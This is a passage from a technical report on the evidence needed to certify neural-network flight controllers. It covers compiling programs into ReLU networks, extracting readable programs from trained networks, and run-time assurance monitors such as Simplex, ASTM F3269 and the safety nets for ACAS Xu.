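u = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − z)) − 1

This network gives the same output as the example controller for every z, even though it has one neuron in each of two layers and the controller has two neurons in one layer. The evidence therefore has to identify the exact program and compiler version that produced a set of weights.

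Interpolation in a table uses the same method as the limiter. Suppose a controller's gain is 2 at an airspeed of 100, 1 at 150 and 0.5 at 250, with straight lines in between and constant values outside. The slope is −0.02 in the first interval and −0.005 in the second, so

gain = 2 − 0.02·ReLU(v − 100) + 0.015·ReLU(v − 150) + 0.005·ReLU(v − 250)

Each point in the table needs one neuron. The controller would normally then multiply this gain by an error signal, but a ReLU network cannot compute that product exactly, because the product of two varying inputs is a curved surface and the network can produce only flat pieces. A compiler can approximate the product of the gain g and the error signal e through the identity g·e = ((g + e)² − (g − e)²)/4, replacing each square with straight segments. With segments 0.1 wide, the product is wrong by at most 0.000625. If the gain runs from 0.5 to 2 and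 the error signal from −5 to 5, this approximation takes about 230 neurons, while an ordinary processor multiplies the two numbers in one instruction.

### Branches that jump

The translator's check that neighbouring branches meet is essential. Consider a program that returns 1 if z is above 1 and 0 otherwise, to switch on a warning. Multiplication, addition and ReLU are all continuous, meaning that their outputs never jump, so no combination of them can jump either. The best a ReLU network can do is a steep ramp:

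w = k·ReLU(z − 1) − k·ReLU(z − 1 − 1/k)

The network's output is a ramp that rises from 0 at z = 1 to 1 at z = 1 + 1/k, and it is correct everywhere else. With k = 1,000, the error region is 0.001 wide. A larger k narrows the region but doesn't reduce the worst error inside it, because just above z = 1 the program returns 1 and the network returns almost 0. Moving the ramp to straddle the boundary can at most halve the worst error, since any continuous output has to pass through 0.5 between 0 and 1.

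The errors can be stranger when a branch selects between two commands. Suppose a and b both lie between 0 and 10, and a switch s should select a when it is 1 and b when it is 0. A standard construction is

u = ReLU(a − 10(1 − s)) + ReLU(b − 10s)

This is exact when s is 0 or 1. But if a and b are both 5 and s is 0.5, halfway up its ramp, the network commands 0, although both branches of the program command 5. A developer therefore can't assume that the network's output in the error region lies between the outputs of the two branches.

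A ramp can reproduce a hard threshold exactly when the inputs are digital. If z arrives in steps of 0.01, a ramp from 1.00 to 1.01 is exact for every input that can occur, because no input falls between its ends. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied networks that large language models had written weight by weight to play the video game Breakout, with the board encoded as zeros and ones. In the network by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the deciding neurons have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, even for boards that cannot occur in the game. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used weights of ±3, and exact rules describe its network only for boards that can occur. A proof for a network like Claude's has to state which inputs it assumes, and somebody has to show that the sensors deliver no others.

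### What existing compilers do

The idea dates back to at least 1995, when Frédéric Gruau and colleagues described a compiler that turned Pascal programs into neural networks. Most of the recent work comes from research on how language models function and how networks learn.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language that describes operations on sequences, such as computing what fraction of the symbols so far were an "x". The compiler converts the program to a graph and works out every value that each operation can produce. It then turns each operation into a block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers and assembles the final weight matrices. Every variable gets its own part of the network's internal state, so a reader can label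 each number that passes through. The compiler implements functions of categories as lookup tables and approximates functions of numbers. It is meant to give researchers networks whose mechanism is known, so that they can test their tools for interpreting trained networks.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds loops and writes much of the program as rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable". Each row of one weight matrix encodes the conditions of one rule, and the matching column of the next matrix encodes its result. This link between rules and weights is close to the tracing that DO-178C requires. Using rules also keeps networks small. One program had more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values, but its network needed fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons in the part that applies the rules.

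Neither compiler comes with a proof that its output is correct. In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) give such a proof for a small language called Cajal, and they know of no earlier proof for a compiler of this kind. Cajal represents true as the pair (1, 0) and false as (0, 1), and turns each function into a matrix. "Not", for example, becomes the matrix that swaps the two numbers. They prove that a complete program with a true-or-false result gives a value exactly when its compiled neurons output the pair for that value. A follow-up, *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (final version June 2026), extends the language to counting numbers and loops, using neurons whose outputs feed back into them. Its proof covers the translation rules, but not the roughly 200 lines of Python that implement them.

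*The Neural Compiler* (Sheneman, 2026) comes closest to ordinary engineering calculations. It translates arithmetic expressions with 51 built-in operations, including minimum, maximum and "if", into a module for the machine-learning library PyTorch. The module calls PyTorch's own version of each operation, so it can handle jumps, but it contains a list of instructions where a ReLU network would have weights.

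| Compiler | Could it compile the limiter? | Evidence that the output matches the program |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Only for a finite list of inputs | The method of construction; numerical functions are approximate |
| ALTA | Only with z sorted into intervals and a finite list of outputs | Agreement up to numerical approximation; tests on samples |
| Cajal | No, it has only true and false | A theorem about the translation rules |
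| Cajal with loops | No, it adds only counting numbers | A theorem about the translation rules |
| The Neural Compiler | Yes, but not into ReLU weights | Proof sketches |

So none of the five compilers would produce the example controller, which has two neurons and gives the exact output for every real z. The rules for producing it fit on a page, which suggests that the gap is due more to researchers' interests than to technical difficulty. None of these papers applies its compiler to a controller for a vehicle or plant, or reports submitting a compiled network to a certification authority.

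In *Compile by Training* (2026), "compile" means generating examples from a description in ordinary language and training a small model on them, so for certification the result is a trained network. The paper advises that applications needing guaranteed correctness should check the outputs or keep deterministic control paths.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

A developer can get evidence about the translation by proving the compiler correct once, as CompCert's developers did for C. The proof is by induction on the structure of programs, with a case for each translation rule. For example, one rule translates max(a, b) into b + ReLU(a − b). This expression equals b + (a − b) = a when a is at least b, and b otherwise, so the network for max(a, b) is correct if the networks for a and b are. Once every rule has such a proof, the result holds for programs of any size. The proof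 also has to cover the compiler's actual code, as CompCert's does for nearly all of the translation, because a proof about the rules alone would not reveal a sign error in the Python code.

The alternative is *translation validation*, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks each network against its source program. For the limiter, the checker asks a solver to find

- a z of at most −1 for which u differs from −1,
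- a z between −1 and 1 for which u differs from z, or
- a z of at least 1 for which u differs from 1.

If there is no such z, the network and the program agree on every real number. These are ordinary verification queries, and they all come from the program, so the list of properties is known to be complete. The slightly wrong limiter with the weight 0.99 fails the last query because its output at z = 2 is 1.01. The trained network u = 0.5·ReLU(2z + 2) − 4·ReLU(0.25z − 0.25) − 1 passes all three. The check doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so a trained network that passed it would have equally good evidence.

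Verification queries about a compiled network can take exponential time, as for any ReLU network. A compiler can make them much easier by recording which neurons implement each line of the program. The checker can then confirm one small piece at a time, as it does with the certificates that Marabou produces. Where the program's output jumps, the queries have to exclude the ramp that approximates the jump in the network, and the developer has to justify that exclusion separately. Both methods assume exact arithmetic, so the developer also needs separate evidence about rounding errors.

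The methods differ most in tool qualification. A compiler whose output nobody checks would need qualification at TQL-1 for Level A software. A mathematical proof of the compiler's correctness would be strong evidence, but the developer would also have to meet DO-330's other objectives for requirements, testing and configuration control. With translation validation, the compiler needs no qualification because another tool checks everything it produces. That checker, like a network verifier, needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4.

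For a first project, translation validation looks like the better choice. It also works when the compiler is very unreliable. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a Breakout network three times, and the results scored 514, 550 and 307. No authority could qualify a translator this inconsistent, but a sound checker could accept a good network from it and reject a bad one. They also had two language models translate one of Astra's networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This agreement is impressive, but the test covered only a sample of states, and a certification checker would have to cover all of them.

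### Why keep the network?

The main objection is that a developer who has the program could certify it and drop the network. The limiter consists of two comparisons and three assignments. DO-178C already covers such code, CompCert translates it, and certification authorities have decades of experience with it. Compiling the program into a network adds a translation step that needs its own evidence, and the resulting network at best does what the program did.

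Sheneman states that for a single equation, his compiler is no more accurate than PyTorch code written by hand. Goworek and colleagues conclude that code is still the better and more efficient way to express a strategy, and Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as its programs. Compilation also does not help when there is no program to compile, which is the case for the tasks where engineers most need neural networks. When Astra was asked to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, they averaged 50 percent accuracy, while training the same type of network gave 97 percent.

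One argument for compiling control rules into a network is that an aircraft that already carries trained networks could run the rules on the same inference engine, which would leave less software to certify. The saving is probably small, because ordinary code still has to read the sensors, scale the inputs and pass on the command. Even *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), which builds one network into another to avoid running it separately, keeps a conventional program for routing and decoding. If the aircraft has no special hardware and the developer generates C code from the network, the rules go from code to weights and back to code. Sharing an engine can also make the aircraft less safe, because if a trained network and the compiled limiter that restrains it run on the same chip, one fault can disable both.

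Compiling a program into a network is useful for analysis. A verifier for ReLU networks can't analyze C code, but it can treat a trained network followed by a compiled limiter as a single network and prove properties of the combination. The aircraft could still run the limiter as ordinary code, provided the developer shows that the code and the compiled network agree.

Another argument for compiling is speed. Hardware for neural networks performs many multiplications at once, and a compiled network evaluates all its branches in parallel. But for most controllers, evaluating every branch adds work that the program avoids. A program can find its place in a table of 1,000 points with about ten comparisons, while the compiled version evaluates 1,000 neurons every time. In the Breakout network that Astra wrote for the original experiment, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, so hardware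 that processes every weight does about 25 times as many multiplications as necessary. Networks were attractive for ACAS Xu because they could shrink a two-gigabyte table, but an exactly compiled network would be no smaller than the table, since it would need a neuron for every table point.

A compiled network is a good starting point for training. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues trained networks to return an image unchanged if it showed the digit 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. A network with a compiled "if" learned to do this, while an ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights learned to output a 1 regardless of the input. A controller's developer could compile the rules that engineers already trust, then use training to improve on them.

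Unfortunately, the evidence doesn't survive the training. Suppose training moves one output weight of the example controller from 1.00 to 1.01:

u = 1.01·ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

At z = 1 the output is 1.02, which a tolerance might allow. At z = 100 it is 1.01 × 101 − 99 − 1 = 2.01, twice the limit. The compiler's proof still holds, but only for the network before the change. Translation validation would detect the difference immediately, but the developer would then have an ordinary trained network and need one of the other kinds of evidence.

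Good test results do not show that a network still runs the program compiled into it. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled network that sorts numbers. They froze all the original weights, trained only one added matrix, and penalised any departure from the original network's internal values. The compressed network sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal values no longer matched the original's, apparently because it had switched to a different way of encoding positions. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer reliable.

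Developers can keep part of the evidence by freezing the compiled part and training only what surrounds it. This works if the proof covers every value that the trained part can send. Cajal's theorem does not cover them all, because trained neurons might send (1.3, 4.7) where the theorem requires (1, 0) or (0, 1). The limiter's proof covers every real number, so if a frozen limiter comes last, the command stays between −1 and 1 however training changes the earlier layers. This guarantees only the command's range, though, and a few lines of ordinary code after the network would provide the same guarantee. If that code ran on a separate processor, it would also keep limiting the command if the network's hardware failed.

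## The case for networks that can be read as programs

Compilation starts with a program, but engineers mostly use neural networks when nobody knows how to write one. Other researchers therefore work in the opposite direction. They train a network to learn the behaviour, convert it into a program that people can read, and deploy that program.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." They say networks learn well because a training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. After training, they argue, a network is only one way of organising a calculation, and ordinary software can be just as efficient. They expect that powerful deployed code "will generally not be neural networks", a prediction they call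 controversial, and that the programs replacing the networks should perform just as well. Each program would carry a formal proof that it meets its specification. They write about advanced AI in general, but a controller should be an easier case because its specification is much narrower.

### Reading the limiter back

An engineer can turn a small ReLU network into a program mechanically, writing one line for each activation pattern that occurs. For the example controller, u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, this gives:

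| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Line of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | z ≤ −1 | If z ≤ −1, return −1 |
| On | Off | −1 < z ≤ 1 | Otherwise, if z ≤ 1, return z |
| On | On | z > 1 | Otherwise, return 1 |
| Off | On | None | No line |

The trained network with the odd weights 0.5, 2, 4 and 0.25 produces the same three lines, because the multiplications cancel out. The slightly wrong limiter produces a different last line: "otherwise, return 0.99 + 0.01z". A reviewer comparing that line with the requirement would spot the mistake at once, but a coverage report could not reveal it.

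The method depends on there being few patterns. With one input and one layer, each neuron switches at a single value of z, so even 300 neurons give at most 301 branches. With more inputs, each neuron switches along a flat surface, and n surfaces can divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 300 neurons and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 20 billion. Reading one branch per second would take about 630 years.

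The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 neurons, which raises the limit. One layer can divide the space into about 2.37 million regions, and each later layer can divide every existing region that many times again. The limit is therefore (2.37 × 10⁶)⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns. A trained network may use only a tiny fraction of these, but even one in 10¹⁵ would leave more than 10²³ branches. A readable program for a network of this size must therefore be much shorter and behave in nearly the same way as the network.

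### Imitating a trained network

One way to find a shorter program is to have it imitate the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and end in a command. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
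2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree control the simulator, so that its mistakes lead to new states, and record what the network would have done in each.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

VIPER and an older method, DAGGER, both train a decision tree to imitate a neural network, but DAGGER treats all mistakes alike. VIPER samples each state s in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward expected when the network acts from s onwards and Q(s, a) is the total expected if it first takes action a. Training therefore concentrates on states where a wrong action could lose the most reward. To get a perfect score at the video game Pong, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes and VIPER needed 769.

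Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong whose physics they could write down, and extracted a tree with only 31 nodes. It played perfectly in simulation. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail in this case, so the imitation had introduced the fault. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and proved in under five seconds that it never loses. Few engineers could repair a neural network by hand like this. But the example shows that a developer can't use the network's test results as evidence for the program that imitates it.

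In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. They restricted the search to programs that switch between PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which respond to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. One of the resulting programs, which controls the accelerator, is short enough for a control engineer to review in minutes. Its single "if" statement sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise.

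The programs were 13 percent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 percent slower on the harder one. However, they completed all four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. When Verma and colleagues blocked two important sensors half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21.

Part of this advantage may come from using fewer inputs. The accelerator program reads only two of the 29 available sensors, so it has fewer ways to go wrong on an unfamiliar track. A network restricted to those two sensors might also have done better. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines the racing task and two others, and finds that the usual tests are a poor measure of how well programs generalise.

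### Networks that become logic circuits

Imitation can introduce errors because the tree or program is a separate object from the network. *Logic gate networks*, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in trainable form in 2022, avoid a separate imitation step. Each neuron is a logic gate that takes two bits and returns one. There are 16 possible gates, and training has to choose among them. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) gives the formula for a neuron's output during training:

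o = p₁f₁(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

The functions f₁ to f₁₆ are smooth versions of the gates (for example, AND becomes a × b), and training adjusts their shares p₁ to p₁₆. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest share.

Replacing a neuron's mixture of logic gates with its most heavily weighted gate can change the network's behaviour. Suppose a neuron ends up as 60 percent AND and 40 percent OR. For the inputs 1 and 0, the mixture returns 0.4, but the AND gate alone returns 0. *Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses this difference, called the *discretization gap*. The developer has to collect evidence from the final circuit, since results for the mixture describe a different function.

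*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) extended the idea to continuous control. Its circuits turn each sensor reading into 63 bits, each recording whether the reading has reached a particular threshold. Two layers of about 1,024 small lookup tables process the bits. Each table reads six bits and returns one. The circuit then counts the ones in each group of outputs and looks up the command for that count.

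A circuit like this can approximate the limiter with no lookup tables in the middle. With 20 thresholds at −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1.0, the rule is

u = −1 + 0.1 × (number of thresholds that z has reached)

The command is always within 0.1 of the correct one. The count has only 21 possible values, so a reviewer can check the command for each and confirm that it never exceeds 1 for any z. The slightly wrong limiter's error therefore could not occur.

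Kresse and Lampert compared their circuits with ordinary networks on five simulated walking and running tasks. The circuits performed about as well on four, including a humanoid with 376 inputs, but scored 35 percent lower on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

Logic circuits also suit formal verification. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated logic gate networks into formulas for a satisfiability solver and checked global robustness, which covers the whole input domain instead of small regions around recorded inputs. They tested classifiers, so their results do not yet show that the method works for a controller in a closed loop.

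These circuits may be hard for people to read. Two layers of 1,024 tables with 64 entries each contain 131,072 bits, and engineers cannot trace the value of any particular bit to a requirement. Kresse and Lampert claim only that engineers can see which inputs and thresholds a circuit uses. This is still useful because it can rule out the effects of some faults. In the humanoid task, an average of 101 inputs had no connection to the circuit, so a sensor fault confined to those inputs could not affect the command.

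### Programs recovered from the weights

A third group of researchers examines a network's internals to try to work out which algorithm it has learned. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a memory between items. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights by undoing arbitrary choices, such as the scaling factors in the trained limiter. If the memory states then form clear clusters or a regular grid, MIPS labels them with bits or whole numbers and searches for the simplest formulas that connect them.

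MIPS produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks. One program uses the standard method for adding binary numbers, including the carry, and Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that it works for numbers of any length. MIPS failed on other tasks when the memory states were noisy or when the network stored information as continuous quantities, which is how most controllers represent the world. It also failed to recover programs that track the minimum or maximum of a list, operations that control programs use routinely.

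Michaud and colleagues also left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so their 52 percent success rate applies only to networks that already made no mistakes in testing.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

An extracted program can serve as evidence in two quite different ways, depending on whether the aircraft runs the program or the network.

If the program replaces the network, the developer has ordinary source code and can follow DO-178C, and the certification authority need not study the network. Verma and colleagues describe their work as replacing the network with readable source code. The extraction method needs no qualification if people check everything it produces.

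The requirements must still come from a source other than the extracted program. If the team wrote them by describing that program, the program would automatically comply with them, even where it was wrong. The constants also need justification. A search algorithm set one gain in the racing program to 48.79, and an engineer would have to show that this value gives stable control, as for any other gain.

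If the aircraft still runs the network, the program is only an explanation. It may help engineers find faults and address EASA's explainability objectives, but proofs and tests of the program do not apply to the network unless the developer proves that the two agree. Michaud and colleagues' Dafny proof, for example, applies to the Python adder, not to the network it came from.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how far an explanation of a network can support a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that the networks give most attention to the larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. They then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

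| Type of proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Using the explanation made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the proof relies more on the explanation, because the explanation leaves out many small numbers in the weights that look like noise, and the proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a controller guaranteed to be right 95 percent of the time might give one wrong command in twenty.

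Later work aims for stronger guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to mechanisms extracted from parts of a transformer, so that a small program can check them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that finds a part of a network and proves that the part agrees with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. Such a proof is close to what certification would need, but the paper notes that this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

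### What an equivalence proof requires

To show that a network N agrees with a program P, the developer has to prove that

|N(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

where X is the operational design domain and ε is the largest acceptable difference. This is the check that translation validation makes for compiled networks, except that an extracted program usually agrees with its network only approximately.

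The physical system limits how large the tolerance ε can be. For the tilting machine, x(next) = 1.2x + u, the barrier at a tilt of 4.5 gave a proof of safety for all time. If the network's command can differ from the program's by 0.1, the worst next tilt from the barrier is 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5, which is just acceptable. With any larger tolerance, the machine could cross the barrier.

The tolerance ε also limits where an explanation is valid. If ε is 0.05, the correct three-branch limiter is a valid explanation of the slightly wrong network only for z up to 6.

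The proof must also cover inputs that the program ignores. If the program reads two sensors and the network reads 29, the program and the network must agree for every possible combination of the other 27 readings. A tree with a fixed command at each end point jumps from one command to another, so either the tolerance must cover half of each jump or the developer must justify excluding the inputs around it, as for a compiled network.

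For a network with memory, showing that it matches the program on single inputs isn't enough. The developer needs a relation between the network's memory and the program's variables that is true at the start and stays true after every step, with matching outputs each time. By induction, the network and program then agree on runs of any length. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses this kind of argument for algorithms recovered from trained controllers, though these controllers manipulate symbols rather than physical machinery. The paper provides eight such certificates, including some for binary and decimal arithmetic on numbers of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs.

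However, these certificates apply to the recovered algorithms, and their link to the trained network is partly empirical. One extracted set of states and transitions stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which the paper describes as finite evidence of stability. A safety authority would want a proof that no further run could add a state.

As with a compiled network, a developer who can prove agreement would usually find it simpler to run the program.

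### Programs that are too long or too weak

The usual objection is that a program short enough to review will control the system badly, and one that controls it well will be too long to review. The measured results partly support this:

| Task | Readable controller | Its result | Network's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
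| HalfCheetah, 2018 | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Racing, easier track | Short program | 61.6 s per lap | 54.3 s per lap |
| Racing, harder track | Short program | 158.9 s per lap | 109.7 s per lap |
| Humanoid, 2025 | Circuit, about 2,000 tables | 6,100 | 6,200 |
| HalfCheetah, 2025 | Circuit, about 2,000 tables | 7,500 | 11,500 |
| HalfCheetah, 2025 | Circuit, about 33,000 tables | 10,300 | 11,500 |

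Tegmark and Omohundro expected no loss in performance, which is true for the simplest tasks and nearly true for the humanoid. HalfCheetah is the clearest counterexample. The 2018 tree lost only 4 percent, but it imitated a network that scored far below the 2025 network. The larger circuit recovered most of the lost performance with 16 times as many tables and finer input thresholds.

The HalfCheetah tree would fill nearly 200 pages at 50 nodes to a page. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not really interpretable because people can't work through their calculations. Better algorithms may help, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available compromise between size and performance. But changing the type of program is unlikely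 to solve the problem everywhere, because *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared several types and found that none gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

Tegmark and Omohundro's approach suggests a different reply, that people need to read only the specification because a small, trusted checker can confirm the proof that the code meets it. Large trees suit this approach. Bastani and colleagues took less than three seconds to calculate how robust the 769-node Pong tree was at a given state. On a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and it failed to finish one case within an hour. But a developer who relies on such proofs is proving a program's properties rather than reviewing it, so the evidence is only as complete as the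 specification. A person would still have to review the code for extraneous functions.

Most of these programs need inputs that already have a meaning. VIPER's Pong tree receives seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, which other software has extracted from the image. In an aircraft that lands by camera, that software would normally be a neural network too large to read as a program, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence for it.

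## The case for a conventional safety monitor around the network

Data records, proofs, compilation and readable programs all provide evidence about the network itself. Many systems engineers would rather do without most of that evidence. They would leave the network at a low assurance level and add conventional software that takes control before the network can cause an accident. Only the conventional software would have to meet the full assurance level, and developers already know how to certify it under DO-178C.

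Engineers call the use of a conventional safety monitor around a neural network *run-time assurance*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until the technology exists to prove enough about neural networks.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a developer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that somebody has proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program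 does.

Controllers are hard to check because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, instead checks whether the system would still be recoverable after the command, which is easier. It has a high-performance controller (here, the network), a simple verified backup, a monitor that selects between them, and a switch that passes on the selected controller's command.

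Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the airplane within conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

A monitor frees the developer of the tilting machine x(next) = 1.2x + u from having to show that the network never lets the tilt pass the point of no return. The developer must instead show that the monitor always acts in time, that the backup can recover from every state in which it might take over, and that the network cannot interfere with either. The network only has to be useful, which means controlling better than the backup and seldom triggering it. The safety argument doesn't require the network's failure rate, so the developer avoids the billions of hours of testing needed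 to measure it.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards body ASTM International first turned this idea into an aviation standard in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), covers any function that has not gone through accepted practices such as DO-178C. It adds an *input manager* to the Simplex parts to check that sensor readings are within range and consistent with one another before the monitor or backup uses them.

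The developer must also work out the system's *coverage*:

coverage = (states from which a backup keeps the system safe) ∩ (states in which a monitor detects misbehaviour)

The symbol ∩ means that a state must belong to both sets. If the tilt sensor reads only up to 3, coverage ends at 3, even though the backup could recover from 4.9. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group revising the standard, explains that the developer must either close any gap with a new monitor or backup, or prohibit operation in that gap.

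The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level of the function they protect, so if the network's function is Level A, all three must meet Level A. Run-time assurance therefore doesn't reduce the evidence required for the most critical functions, but it lets developers produce that evidence for ordinary code. It would also make the Level C limit in the draft ED-324 standard less of an obstacle. Developers can also replace the network after certification with little new evidence.

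ASTM lists the standard as active, but its committee wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft and left out the integration of hardware and software. The committee also noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions, so following the standard doesn't guarantee approval.

### When the switch must act

For the tilting machine, the backup can be the limiter written as ordinary code. The limiter can recover from any tilt below 5 in either direction, but a monitor that waits until the tilt is almost 5 may act too late.

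Suppose the network can issue one more command before the switch takes effect. The worst command pushes the tilt outwards with full strength, so the monitor must act while

1.2x + 1 < 5, which means x < 3.33

If the network can issue n more commands, the monitor must act before the tilt reaches 10/1.2ⁿ − 5, a threshold that falls with each additional command.

| Further commands from the network | Tilt before which the monitor must act |
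|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | No tilt is safe |

In F3269's terms, a tilt of 5 is the *predefined bound*, which the system must never cross, and a tilt of 3.33 is the *trigger threshold*. The standard requires the developer to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. With four further commands, the network could push an upright machine past the bound to a tilt of 5.37, so no monitor could protect it.

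Uncertainty about the physical system also lowers the threshold. If a disturbance can add up to 0.2 to the tilt at each step, the backup can recover only from tilts below 4. The monitor must then act while 1.2x + 1 + 0.2 < 4, which means before the tilt x reaches 2.33.

A monitor that checks each command before it reaches the actuator can be less cautious. It calculates 1.2x + u and rejects the command only if the result is 5 or more in either direction. At a tilt of 4, it would pass any permitted command below 0.2, so a well-behaved network would keep control. F3269 allows developers to monitor the commands, the physical system or both. Checking commands gives the network more freedom, but the check must finish within each control cycle.

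The developer must also decide when to return control to the network. Suppose the network wrongly commands 1 at a tilt of 3.3. The tilt rises to 4.96, and the backup takes 21 steps to bring it below 3.33. If the network regains control there and issues the same command, the cycle repeats. Returning control only once the tilt falls below 2 would make this rapid switching, called *chattering*, less likely.

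In the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the network after recovery and retrains it during operation. The draft aviation standard does not cover retraining in service, but with a sound monitor, the safety argument would not depend on how the network changed.

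### Safety nets for ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran found that the ACAS Xu networks allow some collisions, so the networks need a fallback. The obvious fallback is the table that the networks imitate, but it is too large. A *safety net* keeps only the parts of the table that cover situations where the networks might be wrong.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the input space into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box, they checked that every advisory the network could give was one that the table could give there:

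advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table in the box

A fast verifier, DeepPoly, settled as many boxes as it could in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers then took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The aircraft's computer stores the boxes that fail and their table entries. In flight, it checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box, and uses the table entry if it does. Otherwise it runs the network.

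This gives a guarantee for continuous regions, but only in a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, but a Level A argument would also need to cover the remaining cases. The full space has about 36.8 billion boxes, and the exact solvers would need more than 600 years to check them at the same average rate.

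In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. One advises turns and the other climbs or descents. They trained the networks on every point in the systems' tables, ran them on the same points, and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. In flight, the computer rounds the situation to the nearest grid point before looking for a stored answer.

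| | Damour and colleagues, two designs | Christensen and colleagues, turns | Christensen and colleagues, climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between network and table | 95.4% and 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
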